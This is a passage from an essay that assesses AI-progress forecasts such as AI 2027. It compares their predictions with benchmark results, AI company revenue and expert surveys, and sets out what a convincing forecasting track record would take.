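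Data from other companies points towards slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. On real research work, AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. The *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times higher. *AI 2027* based that curve on METR's kind of task and warned that real work could be different, so the gap alone doesn't refute the forecast. A constant 100-fold gap would also be only about seven doublings. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than forecast, and the gap will widen if that continues.

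### How other forecasters did

A survey run by the AI Digest allows a comparison with people who didn't use the AI Futures models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with results at the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
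| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well without a shared model of AI research. They were an unusual group, since half of them expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. But that half did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark results gave little evidence about which view was right.

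Experts with longer timelines have erred in the opposite direction from *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a reason not to treat expert opinion as the safe choice, though it doesn't show when AI will automate research.

The other alternative is simple extrapolation. AI Futures Project guesses that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, but the forecaster still has to choose the trend. Many people in the survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion. A forecaster using METR's long-run doubling time would likewise have missed the faster growth since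 2024.

### What record would settle the matter

The AI Futures revisions are mostly repeated guesses by the same people about the same few events, so they are a shorter track record than they appear. Before *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, and Lifland's had moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 in December 2024. Forecasters aren't wrong to change their minds, but none of these dates can be scored until AGI arrives or they have all passed.

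Forecasts about nearer events would provide evidence sooner. The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year and has graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This grading is useful, but whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. To measure that, forecasters have to state a probability for each prediction in advance.

Judging forecasts by their track record also takes many predictions. Suppose a forecaster says 80% every time but is right only 60% of the time. Detecting this reliably takes roughly 30 independent predictions, or over 100 if the forecaster is right 70% of the time. *AI 2027* had 15 graded predictions, and nearly half were about computing power, so those tend to succeed or fail together.

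A convincing test would have several teams register probabilities for events one, two and three years away, with fixed definitions and an agreed way to treat deliberate slowdowns. Each team would submit its model's raw output and its adjusted forecast, and both would be compared with a simple trend extrapolation. The guessed parameters would be useful if the raw output kept scoring better than the extrapolation, but if only the adjusted forecasts did, the improvement would come from the forecasters' judgement.

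Conditional models need a different test, in which researchers record the conditions as well as the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for disclosures that would supply much of that record if the companies made them regularly.
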